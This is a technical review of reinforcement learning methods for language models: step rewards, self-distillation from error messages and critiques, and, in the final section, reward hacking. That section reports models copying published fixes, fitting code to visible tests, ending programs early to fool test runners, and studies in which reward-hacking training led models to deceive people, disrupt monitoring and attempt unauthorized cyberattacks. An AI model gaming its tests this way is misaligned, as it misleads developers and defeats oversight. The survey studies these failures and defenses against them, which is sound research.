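TCPO's reward for gains over the best earlier score is a change in a potential, the best score so far. But TCPO doesn't add up the later changes, and its other rewards don't have this form, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Liu and colleagues claim the guarantee for iStar's step rewards. Their proof assumes that the scorer fits the rankings perfectly. It also concerns the sum of the step rewards over a rollout, whereas the algorithm gives each response only its own normalized score.

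### Why DeepSeek gave up step scores

Guo and colleagues list process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts in *DeepSeek-R1*. They give three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labeling is difficult to scale up.
- A policy will exploit a learned scorer, and retraining the scorer takes more computation and complicates the training process.

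The DeepSeek-R1 paper reports that process reward models were useful for ranking answers and guiding a search, but that in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefit was too small to justify the additional computation. The paper gives no figures for these attempts, so we can't tell how good the process reward model was or how large a benefit would have been enough.

Steps are easier to define for agents, because each response to the environment is a natural unit. PRIME scores individual tokens, so it doesn't need to divide a single answer into steps. But having a clear unit to score doesn't make the scores meaningful. A long solution may include an abandoned approach before the one that works, and penalizing the abandoned approach may discourage the exploration that led to the answer.

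Tool results make some steps easy to check. A program can confirm that a search call worked or count the tests that a piece of code passes. But each check covers only one property of the step. A search that works can still be useless, and code that passes most tests may use a method that can never pass the rest. Labels for steps of pure reasoning are still unreliable.

PRIME and iStar address the third objection by updating the scorer during training, which takes extra computation but no new labels. Developers can also change how they combine the scores. PURE, a method that Zhang describes, values a partial solution by the lowest score among the remaining steps instead of the sum of their scores. Three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a larger sum than two steps that score 0.9 each, but their minimum is only 0.1. The policy therefore can't make up for a bad step by adding easy ones,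 though it can still exploit a scorer that fails to recognize the bad step.

### Comparisons at equal compute

In a fair test, both methods use the same number of rollouts, the computation for the step scores is counted, and the final-reward baseline's training does not fail. The comparison of TCPO with GRPO comes close to this. Both use the same basic rollouts, and TCPO's sampled alternatives add only 3% to 5% to the training time. Qwen3-4B, which had a more plausible starting score than the distilled model, solved 86.8% of the MATH-500 problems in at least one of eight rollouts when trained with TCPO, compared with 80.8% with GRPO. On the AIME competitions of 2024 to 2026, it scored 51.1% with TCPO and 50.0% with GRPO, a difference of one problem out of 90.

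More data may help as much as finer credit assignment. When Liao and colleagues also trained the distilled model on the sampled alternatives, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.2% to 69.2%, and training took 25% longer than without any alternatives. They did not give GRPO the same extra training time, so we don't know how much that would have narrowed TCPO's lead.

Cui and colleagues found that PRIME matched the training reward of a leave-one-out baseline with final rewards only in 40% of the training steps, and finished with a training reward 6.9% higher. On WebShop, iStar solved 86.5% of the tasks, compared with 77.4% for the leave-one-out baseline and 81.5% for PRIME. iStar matched the baseline's score in about half as many steps. Neither method needs extra rollouts, but both train a second language model alongside the policy, so they reduce computation by less than they reduce the number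 of steps.

iStar's advantage in conversation was less clear. In difficult role-playing scenarios, its score for reaching a social goal rose from 7.92 to 8.06 out of 10 when the model talked to a copy of itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues call these gains of 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points. The first is about as large as the variation between training runs.

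Step rewards have a weaker record where final rewards already work well. Uesato and colleagues found no clear improvement in final answers, and GTPO led GRPO by less than a point on the AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 competition sets. Wang and colleagues found that on Codeforces problems, rewarding every attempt with the plain share of tests passed did worse than a binary final reward. Guo and colleagues did not find the benefit worth the extra computation. They worked at a much larger scale than the recent studies with positive results, most of which trained models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

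These comparisons could also miss an advantage of step rewards. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that researchers still evaluate agents mainly by whether they complete the whole task. Uesato and colleagues found the clearest difference between step rewards and final rewards in the reasoning behind correct answers, which a completion rate doesn't measure.

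## Learning from what the error message says

A step reward reduces an error message to a number and loses details such as the faulty line. Other methods use the text itself in the update. They aim to improve the policy's first attempt, so that the policy no longer needs the message after training.

### Scoring a failed answer again

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from Hübotter and colleagues, uses the same model as both student and teacher. The student predicts each token from the question alone, while the teacher also has the feedback in its prompt.

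1. The policy samples several answers to a question, eight in the main experiments.
2. The environment runs each answer and returns a message.
3. The training code builds a new prompt from the question, the message and an instruction to solve the question correctly.
4. It puts the original answer after this prompt, and the model computes the probability of every token in the answer again.
5. The update moves the student's predictions toward the teacher's.

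The teacher only scores existing text. A model can score all the tokens of a text at once, which is much faster than generating them one by one, so SDPO takes only slightly longer per step than GRPO.

The loss adds up, over the tokens of the answer, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of predictions, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If $\pi(v)$ is the student's probability for a possible next token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the teacher's, which the update holds fixed, the gradient at one position is

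$$\nabla_\theta \sum_v \pi(v) \log\frac{\pi(v)}{q(v)} = -\sum_v \pi(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{\pi(v)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(v).$$

A second term drops out because the probabilities always add up to one. What remains has the form of a policy gradient, with a log ratio as the advantage. For answer $i$ with message $f_i$, the two methods compare as follows:

$$A^{\text{GRPO}}_{i,t} = R_i - \mu, \qquad A^{\text{SDPO}}_{i,t}(v) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f_i, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

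GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. SDPO gives a token a positive advantage if the error message makes it more likely, a negative one if the message makes it less likely, and one close to zero if the message makes little or no difference.

In an example from the paper, the question asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes *n*, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this sentence in view, most of the answer stays as likely as before, but the part that extends the range to *n* becomes less likely. Suppose the probabilities for the token after `n` change like this:

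| Possible next token | Without the message | With the message | SDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus sign (the model's choice) | 90% | 10% | −2.2 |
| Closing bracket | 5% | 85% | +2.8 |

GRPO would treat the answer as a failure and, with a group mean of 0.25, give every token an advantage of −0.25, including the function's name. It also updates only the tokens the policy sampled, whereas SDPO directly raises the probability of the closing bracket, which the policy didn't write.

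The teacher scores each token in the context of the answer as written, including any mistakes. In the remainder task, once the slow program has started a loop over every divisor, the rest of the loop is still a sensible continuation. The useful signal should therefore fall mostly where the program first goes wrong.

SDPO's advantage does not contain the reward, so if the model misreads a message, the update follows the misreading. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that this makes SDPO a biased way to maximize expected reward. Training can also become unstable because the teacher changes along with the student. When the teacher always used the latest weights, the best accuracy on programming problems was 36.1%, and training eventually diverged. A teacher frozen at its initial weights reached 48.8%, and two kinds of slowly changing teacher reached 49.3% and 50.6%.

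### Results on 131 programming problems

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on 131 problems from LiveCodeBench. After 80 steps, the model solved 48.8% of them when trained with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, averaged over three runs each. Before this training, it solved 27.9%. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. The model saw no error messages during these evaluations, so the improvement came from changes to its weights.

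But the evaluation used the same problems as the training. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation (SDPO)* (ecosyste.ms, 2026), a copy of the documentation for the method's code, explains how to split the unit tests, rather than the problems, into training and test sets. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists all 131 problems under both training and evaluation. Training used a random half of each problem's tests, and evaluation used all of them.

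The comparison with GRPO is still fair in one respect, because both methods trained on the same problems. It shows that SDPO learns the problems it trains on faster and better, but not that the model has become better at programming in general. The comparison with leaderboard models is much weaker. Hübotter and colleagues point out that SDPO scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4's 40.5% on the public leaderboard. That leaderboard is meant to measure performance on unfamiliar problems, but the 8-billion-parameter model had trained on the problems it was tested on. GRPO also beat Claude Sonnet 4, with 41.2%, which suggests how much training on those problems raised the scores.

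SDPO's other experiments, which covered four sciences and the use of software tools, kept some questions for testing. The environment returned only a reward, so for a failed answer, the teacher's prompt contained a successful answer from the same group instead of an error message. Across two models, SDPO averaged about 70% after five hours and GRPO about 67%. The largest gap was in chemistry with Olmo3-7B, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%, though GRPO reached 67.7% when the researchers tuned its settings for that model and subject. GRPO did better in biology with both models. According to Kim and colleagues, the chemistry questions belong to only six types, so even the test questions were of types the model had seen in training.

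### Richer information or finer credit

SDPO learns from more information than a pass or a fail, and it also gives each token its own advantage. To separate the effects of these two changes, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer and gave every token the average. This version assigns credit as coarsely as GRPO but still beat it on the programming problems, so the extra information helps by itself. Giving each token its own advantage improved the results further, and the version that also gave advantages to tokens the policy hadn't written did best.

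The extra information comes from two places, however. When an answer fails but another in its group passes, the teacher can read the successful one. This requires only the pass-or-fail results that GRPO also has. The environment's messages are what GRPO truly lacks. Another experiment varied the contents of the teacher's prompt:

| Added to the teacher's prompt | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
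|---|---|---|
| Environment's message | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Successful answer from the group | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both sources | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both sources and the failed answer | 39.3% | 44.5% |

The results in the last column come from the first 60 training steps, while GRPO's 41.2% is from step 80, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, messages alone clearly did not produce SDPO's lead. Using only successful answers worked about as well as GRPO, and adding messages raised accuracy by 5.7 points.

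The default settings suggest why successful answers and error messages work so well together. According to ecosyste.ms, the code adds an error message only when no successful answer is available, and the prompt template in the paper follows the same rule. If at least one answer in the group passes, SDPO can use it as feedback on the others. If all of them fail, GRPO has no signal, but SDPO can still use the error messages.

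Including the failed answer in the prompt made things worse. The teacher then tended to repeat it, and its new answers got the same output from the environment 30% of the time, compared with 10% without the failed answer. The student's predictions also became less varied, which limits exploration.

A model must understand a message to teach itself from it, and small models are worse at this. SDPO's lead over GRPO was large for Qwen3-8B and slight for the smaller Qwen3 models. SDPO did worse than GRPO with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B. Combining the two methods' advantages, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, worked better than SDPO alone for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and slightly worse for the larger ones. The experiments don't show whether SDPO's lead keeps growing above 8 billion parameters.

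### Learning before the first success

The clearest evidence that error messages alone can teach a model something comes from problems it almost never solves. Hübotter and colleagues picked 19 such problems and trained Qwen3-8B on each separately. For nine of them, 64 independent attempts had less than a 3% chance of including a success. GRPO can't start learning on such a problem until an answer passes, whereas SDPO updates the weights after every batch of 16 failures.

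On the nine hardest problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs. Independent attempts succeeded in 41.5% of runs, and retries with earlier messages in the prompt succeeded in 35.6%. The retries had to drop the oldest messages once the prompt was full, which may explain part of the gap. SDPO was the only method to solve one of the problems, which it first did after 321 attempts. SDPO's many small updates also did better than letting the untrained model read one message and try again, which never worked on most of the 19 problems.

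Hübotter and colleagues report that SDPO needed a third as many attempts as the alternatives, but this compares the methods only at the point where each has a 22% chance of having solved a very hard problem. With unsolved runs counted as 2,750 attempts, SDPO averaged 1,739 attempts on these problems and independent sampling averaged 2,180. SDPO was slower on some problems, and the selection left out problems that none of the three methods solved.

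### Why practice with critiques may not improve first attempts

Song and colleagues measure success by the model's first attempt, since critiques are usually unavailable once a model is in use. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on logic puzzles, mathematics and creative writing, with critiques written by Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times as large. The Llama model answered, received a critique and revised its answer.

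Training with ordinary GRPO on both attempts improved the revised answers, but in most tasks it improved first attempts little more than training on single attempts did. On Knights and Knaves, puzzles about who is lying, first-attempt accuracy was 35.2% with two-attempt training and 37.3% with single-attempt training. RLEF's first-attempt results were similarly mixed.

When a revision succeeds, the policy gradient update raises its probability in a context that includes the critique. This doesn't directly train the policy to write the same answer when it sees only the question. The objective also does little to encourage a correct first attempt. Song and colleagues usually ended a rollout at the first correct answer, so on right-or-wrong tasks, success at the second attempt received the same total reward as success at the first. As in RLEF, the better the policy gets at repairing its failures,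 the less reward it gains from a better first attempt.

The one large exception was a puzzle called Binary Matrix, where first-attempt accuracy was 12.5% with single-attempt training and 95.0% with two-attempt training. A skill learned in one context can transfer to another through shared weights, but this experiment doesn't show how to predict when it will.

### Training the first attempt on revised answers

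In the first remedy, which Song and colleagues call reinforcement learning from text feedback with self-distillation (RLTF-SD), the policy samples a first answer $y_0$ to the question $x_0$, then uses the critique to generate a revision $y_1$. The update changes the probability of $y_1$ given $x_0$ alone, as if $y_1$ had been the answer to the original question. Unlike SDPO, RLTF-SD generates a new answer instead of scoring the old one again.

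The method needs a baseline, and the obvious choice is the mean reward of the group's revisions. For $N$ rollouts on one question, the advantage of revision $i$ would be

$$A_i = R(y_1^i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(y_1^j).$$

If each revision succeeds with probability $q$, a group of $N$ revisions gives no signal with probability $q^N + (1-q)^N$, as in GRPO. The consequence is worse here because good critiques push $q$ close to 1, which reduces the chance of a useful update to about $N(1-q)$. With eight rollouts and $q = 0.99$, 92% of groups give no signal, even if the policy's first answers were all wrong and it now has eight correct ones to learn from.

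Song and colleagues therefore subtract the mean reward of the first attempts:

$$A_i = R(y_1^i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(y_0^j)$$

If 20% of first attempts and all revisions succeed, every revision gets an advantage of +0.8. When revisions always succeed, the signal disappears only once first attempts always succeed too.

The revisions are sampled with the critique in context, but the update trains the policy to respond without it. An exact correction would multiply each advantage by the ratio of the revision's probability without the critique to its probability with it. This ratio is a product over all tokens, so it varies enormously. If each of 500 tokens is 1% less likely without the critique, the ratio is about 0.007. Song and colleagues leave out the correction. This biases the gradient, but training was more stable and the model more accurate than with the corrected versions they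 tried. Training only to imitate successful revisions did worse, because the policy then learned nothing from failed ones.

A comparison in SDPO's programming experiment supports the same conclusion. Imitating the teacher's successful answers scored 42.7%, while SDPO scored 48.8% with half as many generated answers. The imitation version had no baseline, unlike the full RLTF-SD, so the experiment doesn't show how SDPO would compare with that method.

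### Predicting the critique

The second remedy, RLTF-FM (for feedback modeling), trains the policy to write the critique itself. It adds a term to the loss of ordinary two-attempt training:

$$-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)$$

Here $c$ is the critique of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight. Code that trains a model on retries normally masks the critique, but RLTF-FM trains on it, using a separate prompt that asks for a critique.

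Song and colleagues argue that learning to predict critiques improves answers because both tasks use the same internal representation of the problem. If only one answer in a thousand succeeds, it takes on the order of a thousand rollouts to estimate even one component of the reward's gradient reliably, but every failed answer comes with a critique to predict. Their proof covers a simplified model that learns from a fixed batch of rollouts, and it assumes that the critiques are varied enough to inform the parts of the representation that rewards do not affect.

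The table gives first-attempt accuracy without critiques:

| Task | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO's problems | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
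| AIME 2024, trained on DAPO's problems | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The gains are very large on two of the puzzles and modest in mathematics. A three-point gain on the AIME amounts to about one problem out of 30. Song and colleagues suggest that the puzzles benefit more because their test questions closely resemble the training questions. In story writing, which a model graded from 1 to 10, RLTF-SD scored 8.80, RLTF-FM 8.40 and single-attempt GRPO 6.83.

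A much larger model wrote the critiques, and its knowledge can reach the policy through them, which may explain part of the lead over single-attempt GRPO. Two-attempt GRPO received critiques from the same model, so comparing with it gives better evidence for the training methods. The content of the critiques also mattered, since RLTF-SD did considerably worse when they were replaced with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct.

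A model trained with RLTF-FM can also critique its own answers when no outside critic is available. Song and colleagues let it revise its work for up to five rounds. Its accuracy improved more than that of models trained on rewards alone, but most of the gain came in the first few rounds.

### Rewriting the prompt instead of the weights

Feedback can also improve a system without training the model. GEPA, a method for optimizing prompts, has a language model read records of earlier runs, work out what went wrong and rewrite the instructions. It tests the new prompt and keeps a pool of prompts that do well on different examples. A lesson such as "check for a divisor of zero" then applies to every later task. This suits developers who can use a model only through a company's interface.

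Song and colleagues tested a related method, Feedback Descent, which improves text by comparing versions in pairs. It scored 8.25 on story writing, above both forms of GRPO. On Knights and Knaves, its accuracy was 5.5%, about the same as the untrained model's 5.8%, while RLTF-FM reached 88.0%. Better instructions seem to help most when the model already has the skill and needs to know what the task requires. The test covered only one optimizer with one fairly weak model, so the result may not hold for GEPA or stronger models.

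### When feedback gives away the answer

An error message that contains too much information can let the policy succeed without learning how to solve the problem. In *LANPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case by putting the correct answer to each mathematics problem in the prompt during training. The policy learned to use the supplied answer, so its training accuracy rose quickly, but its accuracy on test problems was no better than with GRPO.

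Showing the policy successful solutions to other problems avoids this leak, but it also failed to beat GRPO. The policy often answered directly without using the examples, because they were too specific or barely relevant to the problem.

LANPO, short for Language-And-Numerical Policy Optimization, uses safer text. The policy may reread its own earlier attempt at a problem, but nothing tells it whether that attempt was correct. From other problems, it gets only general principles and common mistakes, and only if the problems are similar. Some rollouts have no such help, and rewards alone determine the update. On four mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy without any help in the prompt rose as follows:

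| Training | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.8% | 62.3% |
| LANPO with its own attempts | 44.3% | 64.0% |
| LANPO with lessons from similar problems | 44.7% | 64.9% |
| LANPO with both | 44.1% | 62.9% |

The gains are small, and combining the two kinds of text worked worse than using either alone. The 14-billion-parameter model trained on its own attempts reached 67.8% when it could also reread and correct an answer at test time, so it had partly learned how to use a second attempt.

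**Leakage through self-distillation.** In self-distillation, the student never reads the extra information, yet it can still leak. Let $q_f$ be the teacher's prediction for the next token when it has read $f$, and let $\bar q$ be the average of these predictions over everything that $f$ might say, given the text the student can see. For any student $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_f\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_f \,\|\, \pi)\big] = I(y_t; f \mid x, y_{<t}) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, \pi).$$

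Training can remove only the last term. The first term, the mutual information, measures how much the next token depends on information the student doesn't have. *DemoPSD* (2026) traces leakage to this gap. SDPO's programming experiments used the KL divergence in the opposite direction, so the formula doesn't apply to them exactly. Even so, no student can match several conflicting teachers at once.

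In the range example, the question asks for the numbers from 1 to *n*, and nothing in it suggests leaving out *n*. A policy that learns to leave it out has learned one person's unstated preference and will be wrong for others. An error message about a division by zero is safer to learn from, because the fault is visible in the program.

If each training question has one fixed reference solution, the student can also reduce the loss by memorizing it. This would improve results on the training questions without helping on new ones.

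### Falling accuracy in mathematics

Kim and colleagues found that self-distillation can make a model worse at mathematics, the most serious problem with the method so far. They used SDPO's code to train several models on about 14,000 mathematics problems, with correct solutions in the teacher's prompt. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell by about 40% on AIME 2024, whereas GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%.

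Their explanation is that a teacher who knows the solution has no reason to hesitate. They asked the same model to solve 100 problems with and without a solution in its prompt, and counted ten words that usually signal doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe":

| In the prompt | Average length | Words of doubt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 13,054 tokens | 182.5 | 30% |
| Solution without its reasoning | 12,036 tokens | 159.8 | 78% |
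| Full solution with reasoning | 1,873 tokens | 8.8 | 98% |

A student that copies the confident style stops checking its work, even though it lacks the solution that made checking unnecessary. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues trained the model to imitate 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view. Its AIME 2024 score dropped from 54.8% to 20.2%. When trained instead on 800 correct answers written without help, it scored 51.0%.

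They also ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten words. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than with SDPO. This supports the view that losing expressions of doubt causes some of the damage. It isn't conclusive, because penalizing common words in correct answers could harm a model in other ways.

The number of training problems also mattered. SDPO learned sets of up to 128 problems quickly and wrote much shorter answers, but GRPO overtook it in training when there were 512. This may explain why SDPO did so well on 131 programming problems and six types of chemistry question. Hübotter and colleagues presented the shorter answers as an advantage, which they may be for familiar tasks.

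These experiments do not directly test learning from error messages, since the teacher read correct solutions. The largest drop also came from including the full reasoning, which SDPO's code removes by default, according to ecosyste.ms. Without the reasoning, the drop was smaller, but the model was still less accurate than before training. *CEPO* (2026) also found that SDPO and a related method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), fell below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks.

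### Letting the reward set the direction

Several newer methods keep the self-teacher but limit its influence. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) proposes RLSD, in which the reward decides whether an answer's tokens become more or less likely and the teacher adjusts only by how much. With GRPO's advantage $A$, the teacher's probability $q$ for a token and the student's probability $\pi$, *CEPO* gives the weight as

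$$w_t = \exp\!\big(\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\log q - \log \pi)\big),$$

which RLSD clips to a narrow range around 1 before multiplying it by $A$. Suppose a failed answer has an advantage of −0.25 and the range is 0.8 to 1.2. A token whose probability halves once the teacher reads the extra information gets −0.30, and one whose probability doubles gets −0.20. In the full method, a further setting can weaken this adjustment.

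This prevents the teacher from pushing the policy toward an answer that the teacher could get only from the extra information. But if every answer in a group fails, $A$ and the update are both zero, whatever the messages contain. RLSD therefore cannot learn before the first success, as SDPO can. *H$^2$SD* (2026) describes a compromise called SRPO, which uses GRPO for successful answers and self-distillation for failed ones.

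*AgentOPSD* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that take many turns. The training code retrieves a "skill", a short text about useful subgoals and actions, from a collection and gives it to the teacher. For each turn, the method adds up the log ratios of the tokens, which shows whether the skill makes the whole action more or less likely. It treats this sum as evidence about whether the rollout will succeed.

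The estimate starts at the group's success rate, and each turn's evidence shifts its log-odds. Evidence of +1 raises a 50% estimate to 73%, but a 95% estimate only to 98%. Turns that move the estimate toward the final result get more of the rollout's advantage, and the others get less. The final result still determines the advantage's sign, as in RLSD.

The experiments include a direct test of whether a gain lasts when the extra text is gone. The table shows success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model in a simulated household and an online shop:

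| Training | Skills shown at test time | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| Self-distillation alone | No | 32.8% | 2.3% |
| GRPO | No | 81.2% | 72.6% |
| GRPO with skills in the prompt | Yes | 88.3% | 81.2% |
| GRPO with skills in the prompt | No | 69.5% | 71.9% |
| AgentOPSD | No | 89.1% | 79.7% |

A policy that read skills during GRPO training came to depend on them. Without them, its success rate on household tasks fell by 18.8 points, to below that of ordinary GRPO. AgentOPSD did about as well without skills as that policy did with them. Self-distillation alone did far worse than GRPO, and on a set of search questions it lowered accuracy from the untrained model's 33.9% to 6.2%.

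Wang and colleagues credit AgentOPSD's gains to its running estimate of success, but simpler methods that also combine GRPO with a self-teacher performed similarly. One reached 88.4% on the household tasks, and another reached 82.8% on the shopping tasks, beating AgentOPSD by four tasks out of 128. The skills also give general guidance for a type of task and don't address particular mistakes. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) comes closer to learning from mistakes in long tasks by building separate information for the teacher at each turn. The policy can then learn from a failed rollout without anyone supplying the correct action.

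## How each kind of feedback can be gamed

All the training methods described so far make high-scoring behavior more likely, whether or not it accomplishes the task. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns a high reward in a way its developers did not want. How a policy can do this depends on the feedback. A final test does not restrict how the policy passes, a visible test report may contain the answers, and a model that scores steps may give high marks to steps that do not help solve the task. Training on the text of feedback carries a related risk, because the policy can learn to rely on feedback that gives away the answer.

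### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Under a final reward, a program that solves the problem and one that exploits the test runner get the same advantage. The model can even learn the exploit faster than correct solutions, because one exploit may work for hundreds of problems, while a correct solution usually works for only one. Updates favoring the exploit then add up across the training set. GRPO also gives a large advantage to a lone success in a group, even when that success comes from an exploit.

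In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team measured how often a model gamed its tests while training to repair real software. The tests check only the final code, so they can't distinguish a repair the model worked out from a copy of the published one. The team had removed later changes from each project's history and cut off network access where a task didn't need it. Even so, the model looked up the published solution in 4.3% of training rollouts, and these passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. It fitted its code to the visible tests in 30.0% of rollouts, and these passed 51.6% of the time. The lower rate doesn't show that this shortcut failed to help, because the model may have used it mainly when it was stuck.

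The team then added a monitor that reads the log of each rollout and lowers the reward for suspicious behavior, such as searching for the original repair. A reviewing agent regularly looks for new shortcuts and adds them to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

| Share of tasks | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
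| Passed, with a shortcut flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed, with no shortcut flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |

A developer who looked only at the test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the same monitor was used both in training and to identify clean passes. It would count any shortcut missing from its list as an honest solution.

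Learning to cheat on tests can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in coding environments where the cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, according to Rogero's summary in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). Training on human preferences removed this behavior from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better, for reasons that researchers don't yet understand well.

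In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They trained the models with DAPO on programming problems, using a pass-or-fail reward based on tests. Three tricks could earn the reward, such as ending the program before the tests could fail. When the prompt described the tricks and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most settings. When the models knew the tricks only from documents in earlier training, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

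The wider misbehavior was less consistent than in Anthropic's study. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of cases in one test, but misbehaved in at most 5.5% of cases in three others.

In a later, larger experiment at Anthropic, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulations with a clear grader, the model took seriously harmful actions to raise its score, including unauthorized cyberattacks, which it had never attempted before this training. In tests without a clear grader, it appeared well behaved, so ordinary safety checks could easily miss the problem. In a September 2026 assessment of real security incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its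 efforts to repair or remove training environments that encourage misbehavior.

Tests of finished models show how often the models cheat, but not what caused the cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 did so on 54.0% of the tasks adapted from SWE-bench. More capable models generally cheated more often, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. He also reproduces a 2025 experiment by the evaluator METR in which a model hacked its reward in 80% of attempts, both with and without "Please do not cheat" in the prompt.

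### Copying the expected outputs

A policy that sees expected outputs in a test report can copy them into its next program, which is why Gehring and colleagues also use private tests. How well these protect against copying depends on how the reward is calculated. Suppose a problem has 5 public tests and 15 private ones, and a program contains only copied answers to the public tests. The program gets no reward if it must pass all 20 tests, but it gets 0.25 if the reward is the fraction passed, which may be more than a genuine attempt that crashes would get.

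Private tests also have to be new to the model. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a set of long programming tasks, draws some of its tests from official collections that anyone can read, so an agent might know the expected outputs without seeing a test report. Its graders therefore add modified tests. Those for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, for example, use different account balances and fee limits, which change the correct answers.

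A program can interfere with the test runner even when the expected outputs are hidden from it. *Multi-step SWE* runs the agent's code under a restricted account that can't read the expected outputs or write to the reward file. It also sets the reward to zero if fewer tests run than expected, so the agent gains nothing by making the program exit early.

Any set of tests checks only some of what a program should do, so a wrong program may pass all of them. A correct program may also fail because the tests require something the instructions never mentioned. *The Verification Horizon* describes tests that required a spelling mistake in the output because the original programmer had made one. A policy can earn the reward on such a task only by guessing the unstated requirement.

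More tests can stop wrong solutions from passing, but language models often write tests that reject correct solutions. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) had models write additional tests to block known wrong solutions, and 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct solution. Adding them without checking them against the correct solution would have made correct answers fail.

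### Safe steps that lead nowhere

When a process reward model scores each step, a policy can earn reward before it reaches the hard part of a problem. Restating the question and outlining a plan are almost never wrong, so these steps tend to score highly, while the first real calculation may be wrong and lose points. If training adds up the step scores, the policy can learn to write more of these introductory steps and fewer calculations.

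Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, observed this in training and proposed PURE, which replaces the sum with the minimum. Consider an answer of four steps, leaving out the baseline:

| | 1. Restates the problem | 2. Outlines a plan | 3. Calculates wrongly | 4. Concludes from the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step score | +0.9 | +0.9 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Sum of this score and later ones | +1.0 | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
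| Value under PURE | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

Summing the step scores makes the two opening steps more likely and the solution attempt less likely, even though the whole answer is wrong. Under PURE, every step up to the worst one gets that step's score, because the earlier steps led to it. Later steps get zero, since they can no longer change the minimum.

Training code can produce these values without a new algorithm. PURE multiplies each score $r_i$ by a weight that is largest for the lowest score, then adds up the results as usual:

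$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the worst step. At $T = 0.1$, which Cheng and colleagues used, the values in the example change by less than 0.01.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 8,000 mathematics problems. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average over five benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. With the minimum, the model learned in about 30% as many steps as it did when trained on final answers alone, and its best saved version reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3%.

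Using the lowest step score as the reward delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Around training step 270, the process scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to write replies such as "Thank you" or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step without seeing later ones, so it gave a polite sentence with no errors a high score. Taking the minimum does not help when a reply has only one harmless step, because that step's high score is the minimum.

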